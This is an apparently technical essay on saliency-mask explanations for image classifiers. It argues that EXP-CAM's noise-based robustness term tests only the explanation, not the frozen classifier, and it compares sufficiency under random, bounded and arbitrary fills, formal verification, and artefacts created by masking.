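# Whether robustness to background perturbation keeps shortcuts out of saliency explanations

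## Saliency masks, shortcuts and the claim to be tested

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns, for each category on a fixed list, a probability that the image belongs to it. The categories may be everyday things, such as chihuahuas, stoves or speedboats, or medical findings, such as pneumonia. The category with the highest probability is the predicted label. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts a network's numerical settings, called parameters, until it labels a large set of example images well. Nobody writes down the rule the network learns. The network trained on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 parameters, too many for anyone to read a diagnosis rule from them.

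Saliency methods try to recover part of a classifier's decision rule, one image at a time, by marking the pixels on which the prediction depends. Researchers want this partly because classifiers often predict the correct label for a bad reason.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) repeats the standard example of cows. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well on "cow" by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. A network may also make the reverse error and describe a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

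The hospital tag is a more worrying case. Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two sites, and one of the features it had learned was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. The hospital alone is a strong predictor of the pneumonia label. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 (the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing).

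That alone does not prove that a pneumonia network uses such information, so the researchers built artificial cohorts in which only the pneumonia rates differed. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third system in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The token was not the only clue to the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so a shortcut can be spread over most of an image as well as confined to a small object in a corner.

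Cows stand on grass more often than on sand, so the correlation between cows and grass exists outside the dataset. The metal token predicts pneumonia only because of which hospitals supplied the images, so that correlation is an artefact of the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls the first kind of correlation "world-induced" and the second "sampling-induced". It also points out that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to name a bird's habitat rather than the bird, the water behind it is the relevant feature.

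*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that ordinary test scores tend to hide the problem, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlations. Larger models still have the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 models that match images to written descriptions. One of their tests, UrbanCars, pastes cars onto town or country scenes and adds a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so that scene and object sometimes point to the wrong type of car. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of car, scene and object where it does worst. Three models with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark (83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0%),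 had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6%.

### Masks and sufficient sets

A saliency mask is the set of pixels in an image that the explanation keeps as the evidence for the classifier's decision. The pixels outside the mask are its complement. To test a mask, one leaves its pixels unchanged, replaces the complement with a fill, and runs the classifier again. The fill can be black, blur, noise, or a different scene.

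Finding a mask is a search problem. In the version that Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, take as their starting point, the search looks for the mask m that maximises

Φ(m⊗x) − λ‖m‖₁ − βS(m)

Here x is the image, m⊗x is the image with everything outside the mask m blurred, and Φ is the classifier's score for the class in question. The remaining terms penalize the number of pixels kept and irregular shapes. Fong and colleagues objected that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so different choices of λ and β give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fixed the area in advance, then looked for the smallest area at which the score still reached a chosen level.

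The idea behind all this is sufficiency. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed to explain a decision by a minimal set of input features whose values alone lead the model to the same decision. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, write the condition for a set S of pixels as

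arg max f(x_S; z) = arg max f(x)

where x_S stands for the original pixels in S, z for the fill in the complement, and arg max for the class with the top score. The condition means little until someone states which fills z it covers, whether a single one, a random sample or every fill in some range. A sufficient set is therefore always sufficient relative to a stated range of fills.

The whole image is trivially sufficient, so these methods also require the set to be small. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "small": either no pixel can be removed from the set without breaking sufficiency, or no sufficient set anywhere in the image has fewer pixels. Finding the smallest set is impractical for large networks, so working methods approximate it. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for one fixed fill, which means no known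 algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Sufficiency concerns only what the classifier does. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the classifier uses, whether or not the classifier should use it.

### EXP-CAM's objective and its claim

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) looks for such masks with a second neural network, a small autoencoder that takes in the image and outputs a mask of the same size. The classifier f is frozen after its training, so only the autoencoder's parameters change. The autoencoder is trained from scratch for each image, which takes a few seconds. Its output m is 1 where a pixel is kept and 0 where it is removed. Multiplying the mask and the image x pixel by pixel (written ⊙) gives the explanation e = m⊙x, in which the complement is zero.

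Seven weighted penalties steer the training. Six of them compare the explanation with the original image or shape the mask:

| Penalty | Formula | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Σ α_ℓ d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e)) | The classifier's internal activations φ at layer ℓ differ between image and explanation |
| Cross-entropy | −log p(y) on e | The original label y has a low probability on the explanation |
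| KL divergence | D_KL(softmax f(x) ‖ softmax f(e)) | The probabilities over all classes shift |
| Area | ‖m‖₁ | The mask keeps many pixels |
| Binarisation | ‖m − m²‖₁ | Mask values lie between 0 and 1 |
| Total variation | Sum of differences between neighbouring mask values | The mask has ragged edges or isolated specks |

The seventh is the robustness term. It keeps the pixels in the mask and fills the complement with Gaussian noise r, that is, random values from a bell-shaped distribution:

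ẽ = m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙r

L_rob = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the frozen classifier gives, on the noisy composite ẽ, to the label y that it gave the original image. If p(y) is 1, the penalty is zero. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The term thus rewards confidence, and a mask can go on lowering its penalty after the label is already safe.

The cross-entropy term has the same property, which affects how to interpret the results. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, the method kept about 5% of the pixels, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 on the full image to 0.53 on the explanation. Suhail and colleagues attribute the rise to removing irrelevant background. That may be right, but the training also directly optimizes for a higher probability of y, so we would expect some rise from the objective itself.

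The robustness term rests on an argument from sufficiency. If the mask holds all the evidence the decision needs, arbitrary changes outside the mask should not change the decision. Suhail and colleagues conclude that the term "discourages solutions that inadvertently exploit background cues or dataset-specific artifacts". The "solutions" here are masks. The classifier is frozen and none of the penalties can alter it, so the term can affect only the explanation. A network that diagnosed pneumonia from a metal token before the procedure will still do so afterwards.

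The claim rests on reasoning about the design, not on a measured result. The ablations in *EXP-CAM*, which compare masks under different loss weights, focus on area and total variation. The weight on the robustness term also varies from image to image. It is 2 for a picture of apples, where the area weight is 24, and 45 for one of a basketball hoop, where the area weight is 55. *EXP-CAM* calls the robustness term a "constraint", which is too strong, because it is one of several terms in the loss and a large enough area penalty can outweigh it.

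The same three researchers had used the term shortly before in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025), and they applied it to skin, tissue, brain and retina images in *Med-CAM* (2026). Misreading the claim would do the most harm in medicine, where surgical skin markings, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray have all misled diagnostic networks, according to the survey of earlier work in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) have a similar hope. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, they fill part of the complement with a distorted copy of the image, and expect this to discourage masks that rely on weak texture or colour correlations. Their claim of sufficiency is more guarded, covering only the composite images that their method builds.

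### From the complement to the background

The robustness term perturbs the complement, but the claim about the term concerns the background, the part of the scene that is not the labelled object. The difference is easy to miss because *EXP-CAM* calls the noise r a "random background" and, a few lines later, refers to "background cues" in the photograph.

The mask's complement and the image's background can differ widely. If a dog fills 40% of the frame and the mask covers 5%, all of it on the dog's face, the complement is the other 95%, and more than a third of that is dog. Noise in the complement wipes out the dog's legs and body along with the lawn. If part of the mask lies on the lawn instead, that part of the background is outside the complement and receives no noise. Perturbing the complement is the same as perturbing the background only if the mask coincides with the object, and nothing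 in the objective refers to the object's outline. Dataset artefacts complicate things further, since a watermark may run across the object itself.

### What "exploiting a background cue" can mean

The verb "exploit" is also vague, and making it precise requires defining a cue. Wang and Lu (2026) give a workable definition in *Inference Dynamics*, where a cue is any part of the image (a piece of the object, a region of background, or another object that often appears alongside it) whose removal lowers the classifier's score for the class it predicted, even if the label stays the same. Under this definition, the complaint that an explanation exploits a background cue could refer to any of three situations.

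The mask may omit a cue that the decision depends on. For example, it may show only the cow when the network would not have answered "cow" without the grass. Such an explanation is unfaithful and makes the classifier look better than it is. Networks do rely on the background in this way. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports that an ordinary network labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. A mask that showed only the bird would explain that label poorly.

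The mask may instead contain the cue. An explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis might keep the metal token, and if the network relied on the token, the explanation is faithful and the fault is in the classifier. Suhail and colleagues are unlikely to want to suppress such masks, because they recommend their method for revealing shortcut learning and show a mask that includes a dog's leash. But a reader who takes "discourages background cues" literally will probably expect the method to suppress them.

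Masking may also create evidence that the original image did not contain, through the outline of the mask or the texture of the fill. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) reproduces a well-known failure of a method that searches for the pixels whose removal would most damage a prediction. In a photograph with a maypole at its centre, the optimised mask left the maypole alone and produced artefacts in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. Such masking artefacts make an explanation unfaithful even when the classifier has learned no shortcut.

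### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to work out by hand helps to keep these cases apart. It detects four things and adds up a score:

score = 2·dog + 2·leash + 1·grass − 3·cat

Each word equals 1 if the thing is visible and 0 if it is not. The classifier outputs "dog" when the score is 3 or more, and "not dog" otherwise. The image to explain shows a dog on a leash, standing on grass, with no cat, so its score is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the label is "dog".

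The dog is the labelled object. The leash and the grass are background, and both are shortcuts because neither makes an animal a dog. The cat is not in the image and can enter only through a fill. A mask keeps or drops each feature entirely. In a sum like this one, we know exactly what each feature contributes, although real networks combine features in far more complicated ways.

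## What the robustness term tests, from random noise to every possible fill

EXP-CAM's robustness term tests a mask with Gaussian noise, but Suhail and colleagues justify the term in terms of "arbitrary perturbations" of the mask's complement. Gaussian noise is a small subset of arbitrary perturbations, and what a pass means depends on the range of fills tested.

### What noise catches

Assume that the toy classifier detects no leash, grass or cat in noise. A mask that keeps only the dog then scores 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the label changes to "not dog" and the penalty rises. The mask must include more of the image to lower the penalty. Adding the leash raises the score to 4, and adding the grass instead raises it to 3. Either restores the label.

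Here the term corrects a real error. A reader shown only the dog would have concluded that the classifier recognises dogs from the dog alone, when it also needed a leash or some grass. But the correction adds background to the mask, so in this case the term does the opposite of keeping background out of explanations.

A black fill would have exposed the same error, since the dog alone also scores 2 on black, and EXP-CAM already uses such a fill in its cross-entropy penalty. Noise helps where black is misleading. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, point out that a black fill favours bright pixels. If the dog is black, replacing its pixels with black hardly changes the image, so a mask can leave the dog out with almost no penalty. Noise does change those pixels, which reveals the omission.

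### Four ranges of fills

A mask S is sufficient for a fill z if arg max f(x_S; z) = arg max f(x). Bassan and colleagues sort earlier methods by the range of fills this condition must cover. The least demanding version uses one fixed fill, such as black. Checking it takes a single run of the classifier, and a pass proves sufficiency only for that fill.

A probabilistic condition draws the fill from a distribution D and tolerates a failure rate δ:

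Pr over z ~ D [arg max f(x_S; z) = arg max f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

The usual check is to sample random fills. If 100 independent fills all preserve the label, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because a mask that failed 3% of the time would pass all 100 draws with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. More draws lower this bound but never bring it to zero, and it applies only to fills drawn from D.

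A bounded condition drops the probability and covers every fill close to the original image:

for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε: arg max f(x_S; z) = arg max f(x)

The distance is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. With values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε = 0.1 lets each value in the complement change by up to a tenth of the full range. Bassan and colleagues call this "robust" sufficiency. Checking it takes either a gradient attack, which searches for a bad fill, or a formal verifier, which tries to prove that none exists.

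The unrestricted condition removes the distance limit, so that z may take any value that an image can have:

for every z in [0, 1]ⁿ: arg max f(x_S; z) = arg max f(x)

where n is the number of pixel values. This is the literal meaning of "arbitrary perturbations". A mask that meets it meets the other three as well, provided their fills are valid images. There are few other implications. A bounded pass covers a black fill only if the complement was nearly black to begin with. A probabilistic pass guarantees nothing about any particular fill, because one exact fill has probability zero under a continuous distribution such as Gaussian noise.

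EXP-CAM's term is a soft version of the probabilistic condition. It penalises low confidence, and confidence limits how often the label can change. When the label does change, the original label y has a probability of at most one half, so the penalty −log p(y) is at least log 2, or about 0.69. It follows that

Pr(label changes) ≤ (average penalty) / 0.69

An average penalty of 0.07 on fresh noise would therefore mean that at most about 10% of noise fills change the label. But the objective doesn't require the average to be that low, because the robustness term is only one of several weighted penalties.

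### From noise to "arbitrary"

Now suppose the mask keeps the dog and the leash. Under noise the score is 2 + 2 = 4, and the mask passes. With a cat in the complement, the score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which gives "not dog". The mask therefore passes the noise test that EXP-CAM runs, even though it fails the test described in the method's justification.

Drawing more noise would not help, because independent random pixels practically never form a cat. Even for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that can each be only black or white, the chance of drawing one given pattern is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰. If the fills are drawn from photographs instead, and 2% of those contain a cat, the dog-and-leash mask fails 2% of the time, so it passes at δ = 0.05 and fails at δ = 0.01.

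Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) ran such an experiment in *VeriX* on masks from Anchors, a popular method that selects image segments intended to keep the label with high probability under random changes. For 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 traffic signs from GTSRB, they laid each mask over other images from the same dataset. A mask counted as robust only if the label stayed the same in every attempt. After 10 attempts, 85% of the digit masks and 72% of the sign masks were still robust. After 100, the shares were 52% and 23%, and after 1,000 they were 37% and 15%. In one case, Anchors selected part of a "keep right" sign, and when that part was placed on a new background, the model classified it as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

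Some of this large fall comes from counting a mask as a failure if it fails on even one of the 1,000 fills. A mask that failed on 1% of fills would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The digit masks that passed all 1,000 were very stable for this range of fills, but many of the others may have failed rarely enough to meet a probabilistic guarantee.

The kind of fill also matters. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, pasted sufficient pixel sets onto 100 plain coloured backgrounds and 100 real images of other classes. The label changed more often on the real images. In the strictest setting, where a pixel set had to keep more than 90% of the original confidence, sets from their own method preserved the label on only about 20% of the real images.

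Chanchal and colleagues explain that a classifier must assign some label to every image, so each background has its own label. A photograph of a bus is strong evidence for "bus", and a few pixels of dog may not outweigh it. When a cat lowers the toy classifier's dog score, the classifier is responding to new evidence, so the mask may still describe the original decision accurately even though it fails the test. Random noise is too weak a test of a mask, but requiring robustness to arbitrary backgrounds is probably too strict. For a claim about background cues, it would be more sensible to test ordinary scenes that contain none of the other objects on the classifier's list.

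### Searching for the worst fill

Sampling finds a bad fill only by luck, whereas a gradient attack searches for one. Bassan and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which starts from a random fill within distance ε of the image. It computes how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel value, moves each value in the complement a small step in the direction that harms the prediction, and brings any value further than ε from the original back within that distance. It repeats these steps several times, leaving the pixels in the mask unchanged.

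For the dog-and-leash mask, such an attack would add cat to the background first, because one unit of cat lowers the score by 3, while removing the grass lowers it by only 1.

Hsieh and colleagues turned the idea into a measure of mask quality. Instead of fixing ε and asking whether the label survives, they ask how far the complement has to move before the label changes:

minimum ‖d‖ such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x) and d = 0 on S

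Here f gives the label and d is the change to the image. A larger value means that the mask contains more of the pixels through which small changes could alter the decision. Hsieh and colleagues computed the measure for masks of increasing size and summarised each curve by the area beneath it, averaged over 100 images per dataset. On ImageNet, pixels in random order scored 17.98. SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction's score among the input features, scored 18.25, barely above random. Plain gradients scored 27.13, and Hsieh and colleagues' own method scored 31.62. Their lead is unsurprising because their method optimises this measure. The random baseline is more informative because it shows how much of a score comes from the classifier rather than from a good choice of pixels.

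A successful attack is conclusive because it produces an image with the mask intact and a different label, but a failed attack proves nothing. In *Don't Lie to Me!*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) stress that such searches often fail to converge, and that a harmful change may exist anyway. The distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum. Relying on attacks also takes a lot of computation. Fel and colleagues calculate that the method of Hsieh and colleagues needs more than 50,000 attacks for a single explanation.

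### Proving that no fill changes the label

A formal verifier works with ranges of values rather than individual images. If the dog and the leash stay fixed while grass and cat each range from 0 to 1, the score lies between 2 + 2 + 0 − 3 = 1 and 2 + 2 + 1 − 0 = 5. The threshold of 3 falls inside that range, so the verifier cannot prove "dog". If the mask also keeps the empty space where a cat could appear, the score lies between 4 and 5, so every fill gives "dog".

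Verifiers for neural networks pass similar ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no fill in the range can change the label. But the ranges tend to widen as they pass through the network, and may include scores that no real fill could produce. A verifier may therefore end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit.

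VeriX, by Wu and colleagues, builds a mask from such checks, one pixel at a time. It starts with every pixel fixed. At each step, it lets one more pixel vary by up to ε, along with the pixels already released, and calls the verifier. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, the pixel joins the released set, which Wu and colleagues call the irrelevant pixels. Otherwise, the pixel stays in the mask. When the verifier is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer, every pixel in the final mask comes with a changed image that gets a different label.

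The test has to vary all the released pixels together. The toy image, for example, has a full score of 5 and a threshold of 3. Removing the leash lowers the score by 2 and removing the grass lowers it by 1, so the label stays the same if either is removed but changes if both are. The order in which VeriX visits the pixels therefore affects the mask. Starting with the pixels the classifier is least sensitive to gave digit masks averaging 181 of 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

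These masks contain a lot of background. For a handwritten "2", VeriX kept black pixels to the left and in the middle of the digit, because white pixels there could have produced a "0" or a "3". Hsieh and colleagues found the same pattern with their method. The same happens with the toy classifier, where a cat subtracts 3 points and the margin is only 2, so every mask that meets the unrestricted condition must include the empty space where a cat might appear. In a photograph, a cat could appear almost anywhere. A mask that withstood every possible fill would probably have to cover most of the scene, and a stricter robustness test would put more background into the explanation.

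### How far verification reaches

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest mask gets harder as the condition gets stronger. For one fixed fill, the problem is already NP-complete. The bounded version is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists generally believe to be harder still. The mask must preserve the label under every fill, so even checking a single candidate is difficult. The probabilistic version is hard for another such class, NP^PP, because checking a mask means counting the fills that fail.

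Even approximating the smallest mask is hard. For an image with n features and any small η > 0, finding a mask guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−η) of the smallest is NP-hard for fixed and random fills. For bounded fills, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1/2−η) is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Since no mask is more than n times the size of the smallest, the first result rules out nearly every useful guarantee from an efficient algorithm, unless P equals NP. These theorems concern the worst case over all networks, so practical methods can still do well on particular ones.

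They are slow, though. VeriX needed about three minutes per digit at ε = 5% and 14 minutes per traffic sign at ε = 0.5%. With a convolutional network, the standard type for images, and ε = 3%, a traffic sign took about three and a half hours. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of nonlinear units, or activations, in the network. With a verifier that is faster but more often inconclusive, VeriX handled a network of about 106,000 activations in about two and a half hours per image, but the masks were larger.

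Two systems from 2026 speed this up. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many pixels at once by adding up the worst damage that each could do and keeping the total within the classifier's margin. In the toy image, that means choosing features whose worst damage adds up to no more than 2. On one traffic-sign network, FAME produced masks of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, took 185 seconds and kept 338. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on a small residual network, a deeper design with skip connections between layers, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME released an average of 241 or 476 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on its configuration, and the second configuration took about 32 minutes per image. In both, more than half of the pixels stayed in the mask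 on average, even though ε was 2/255, a change that a person would hardly notice.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) reuse work from one check to the next, which made their system up to 16 times faster than a VeriX+-style search on networks with about 100 activations. Their largest network had 230,000 activations and 17.2 million parameters. For MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, the mask kept about 457 of 784 pixels, averaged over three images. The verifier found a label-changing image for 207 of those pixels and could not decide the other 249 or so. Each digit took about 74 minutes, on a network already trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2.

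The methods can therefore handle larger networks than before, but the images in these experiments had at most about 1,500 pixels. Suhail and colleagues apply EXP-CAM to ImageNet photographs, which networks usually process at around 50,000 pixels.

A narrower guarantee can take less effort to prove. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the user names one dangerous confusion, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60. The system selects pixels to which that confusion is most sensitive and proves that changing them by up to ε will not cause it. This is useful for safety, but it does not show that the highlighted pixels are sufficient, because only those pixels change while the rest of the image stays fixed.

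### Why a small distance is not another background

The bounded condition covers infinitely many fills and admits no exceptions, but whether it is stricter than a noise test depends on ε. In Wu and colleagues' example, a single image of a handwritten "0", VeriX could release more and more pixels as ε fell from 100% to 10% and then 5%. At 1% it could release all of them, leaving an empty mask. The classifier was certainly using some pixels to recognise the digit, but changing any or all pixels by up to 1% could not alter the label, so the test could not show which ones mattered.

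The toy classifier shows the same effect if each feature can range in strength from 0 to 1. The original image has dog, leash and grass at 1 and cat at 0. Within distance ε, the worst fill lowers the score from 5 by ε times the total weight of the features outside the mask, counting the cat's weight as 3.

| What the mask keeps | Score under noise | Lowest score over all fills | Largest ε at which "dog" survives |
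|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Dog | 2 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Dog and leash | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Dog, leash and cat-free space | 4 | 4 | No limit |

At ε = 0.12, every mask in the table passes, including the empty one. The dog alone fails under noise but scores at least 5 − 6 × 0.12 = 4.28 here, so the bounded test misses the error that the noise test detects. Grass and leash keep at least 88% of their original strength, so both still contribute to the classifier's score.

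The same holds for photographs. Changing each colour value by up to 0.12 can tint a lawn or add a fine texture to it, but cannot turn it into a beach, so a network that uses grass to recognise a cow can usually still do so. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a prediction that withstands the worst small change should also withstand other ways of removing features. That follows only for removals that stay within the distance tested, and replacing a background almost always exceeds it.

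Bassan and colleagues measured the gap on MNIST digits. They generated masks with Anchors, the sufficient-subset method of Carter and colleagues (SIS), and a gradient-based mask search. They then checked how often the label stayed the same under an attack limited to ε = 0.12, under random fills drawn uniformly from the range of pixel values, and under a black fill.

| Method | Pixels kept | Bounded attack | Random fill | Black fill |
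|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.10% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

MNIST digits are white strokes on black. The attack can darken a white pixel from 1 to 0.88 at most, so the strokes outside the mask remain legible, whereas a black fill erases them. For the same classifier and digits, 97.5% of Anchors masks look sufficient under the attack, but only 16.1% do under a black fill. Keeping more pixels did not help, as the gradient search kept 40% of the image and did about as badly on black as Anchors did with 9%. The comparison has no row for an empty mask, so it is hard to tell how much of the 97.5% is due to the choice of pixels and how much to the classifier's own stability. The random-fill results need particular caution for EXP-CAM, whose masks survived noise nine times out of ten but mostly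 failed on black. Black fills can also cause problems, because they produce images unlike anything in the training data.

Bassan and colleagues propose to build the test into training. In their method, sufficient subset training, one network outputs both a label and a mask. It then processes the image a second time with a new fill in the complement. The objective is

L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

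where L_pred penalises wrong labels, L_faith penalises a change of label on the second pass, L_card penalises large masks, and λ and ξ are weights. L_faith is close to EXP-CAM's robustness term, but here the gradients also change the classifier. That had a price in accuracy of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet, while accuracy on MNIST rose by 0.15% under the bounded attack. On ImageNet the masks kept just 0.46% of the pixels, and 80.88% of them survived the attack.

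The choice of fill also changed the masks. On MNIST, training with random fills gave masks covering 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.11% of them survived random fills. Training with the bounded attack gave masks covering 1.42%, with a survival rate of 99.28%. Training with a black fill gave masks covering 23.69%, about 36 times the area under random fills, and 96.52% of them survived on black. Bassan and colleagues tested each network only on the kind of fill it had trained with, so these results don't show whether the five-pixel masks would survive a black background.

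## False evidence created by masking and filling an image

Replacing the pixels outside a mask creates an artificial image, with a fill and a border where the fill meets the kept pixels. The classifier may respond to either of these masking artefacts, so a mask can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the original photograph.

### How a mask changes the output without touching the evidence

In the toy example, a mask that keeps only the dog scores 2 when the rest of the image is filled with noise, one point short of the 3 needed for "dog". If the fill is flat green instead, the grass detector may respond to the colour and raise the score to 3, so the mask passes even though the real lawn is gone. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) warn of the same effect in real networks, where a green fill could raise the probability of "giraffe" because giraffes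 often appear with grass.

The outline of the mask can also add evidence. If the mask keeps a thin strip of pixels running from the dog's neck, the strip may look like a leash against the fill and add 2 points. A mask meant to change the label could leave the dog, leash and grass almost intact but cut two pointed notches that the classifier detects as a cat's ears. The score then drops from 5 to 2, the label changes, and the explanation marks the notches as the important pixels.

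The pattern doesn't need to look like anything, because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes can add up. Consider a classifier whose score is a plain sum over 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. Suppose that replacing any one pixel with the fill lowers the score by 0.01 for half of the pixels and raises it by 0.01 for the other half. Replacing the whole image would leave the score unchanged, since the two halves cancel. But a mask that fades only the 25,088 pixels that lower the score, each by 2%, reduces it by 25,088 × 0.02 × 0.01, or about 5, and a person would hardly notice the difference in the image.

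The problem remains even if every mask value is exactly 0 or 1, as EXP-CAM's binarisation penalty encourages. Completely removing 500 of the "downward" pixels, about 1% of the image, also lowers the score by 5. Such a pattern is adversarial, meaning that a search has built it to change the output and it would almost never arise by chance. Real networks are not plain sums, but a gradient-based search for a mask works much like a gradient attack, so it can produce such a pattern without anyone intending it.

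Masks designed to preserve a label are less prone to creating false evidence than masks designed to destroy one. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) compared the two on ImageNet and saw more artefacts in the destructive masks. They suspect that destroying a label is easier because raising the score of any of ImageNet's 999 other classes is enough, whereas preserving it requires support for one particular class. EXP-CAM preserves the label, so it should be less prone to this problem, but some of the rise in confidence for the Entlebucher could still come from the outline of the mask or the black around it.

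Masking can also mislead more generally, by moving an input away from the data the classifier was trained on. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart, and the classifier separates them perfectly. The training examples determine where the boundary between the classes runs near the data, but elsewhere its course depends on accidents such as the network's random starting parameters. Setting the vertical coordinate to zero moves the points into a region without training data, where the boundary happens to run the wrong way, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Someone who judged importance by this drop alone would wrongly conclude that the vertical coordinate was the important one. Blacking out 95% of a photograph's pixels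 creates a similar problem, because training didn't determine how the classifier should respond to such an image.

### Early findings and remedies

The maypole example comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They searched for the smallest region whose removal destroys the label, by minimising

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))

where m is 1 for pixels left alone, Φ replaces the rest with a fill, and f_c is the classifier's score for class c. The artefacts in the sky appeared with a constant colour as the fill. For a photograph of a cup, the search drew intricate swirls along the rim, even though Fong and Vedaldi had applied constant, noise and blur fills together. They found that constant and noise fills cause such artefacts more easily than blur, because they allow sharp contrasts in colour.

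Their remedies restrict the mask rather than the fill. They optimised a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarged it, which left 784 adjustable values instead of 50,176. They shifted the mask by a few random pixels at each step, so that a pattern relying on exact positions would stop working. They also penalised total variation. In the example above, 500 isolated pixels have about 2,000 edges with their neighbours, while a compact block of 500 pixels has about 90, so the scattered pattern receives a much larger penalty.

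To check their results, Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks, reduced them to black and white, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each of the three fills. The class probability fell quickly in every case, which is good evidence that the location of these masks mattered more than their fine detail.

In the same year, Dabkowski and Gal showed that a mask could alter a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly and still stop the classifier from recognising the cat. They argued that a mask optimised for a single image overfits to that image, so they trained one masking network on 250,000 images instead. A network that has to produce masks for many photographs is less able to build an adversarial pattern for each. EXP-CAM trains a new autoencoder for every image, so it lacks this protection. It still has a total variation penalty, and the autoencoder's architecture may also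 make some patterns harder to produce.

Dabkowski and Gal also varied the fill during training. Half the time they used a strong blur of the original image, and otherwise a random colour with added noise. They report that this greatly improved the masks. Neither fill would have been ideal alone. Blur creates few sharp edges but leaves evidence, since a blurred seashore still looks like a seashore. Colour and noise remove the evidence more thoroughly but create a visible border.

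### Checking whether the evidence was gone

If a mask lowers a classifier's score by removing evidence for the label, filling the hole from the surrounding pixels should not restore the correct prediction. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, tested this by training a masking network to confuse one frozen classifier, removing the pixels it selected, and giving the resulting images to 37 classifiers. Most failed to classify them correctly. Accuracy rose sharply when they filled the holes with a simple inpainting algorithm, which extends nearby colours into the gap.

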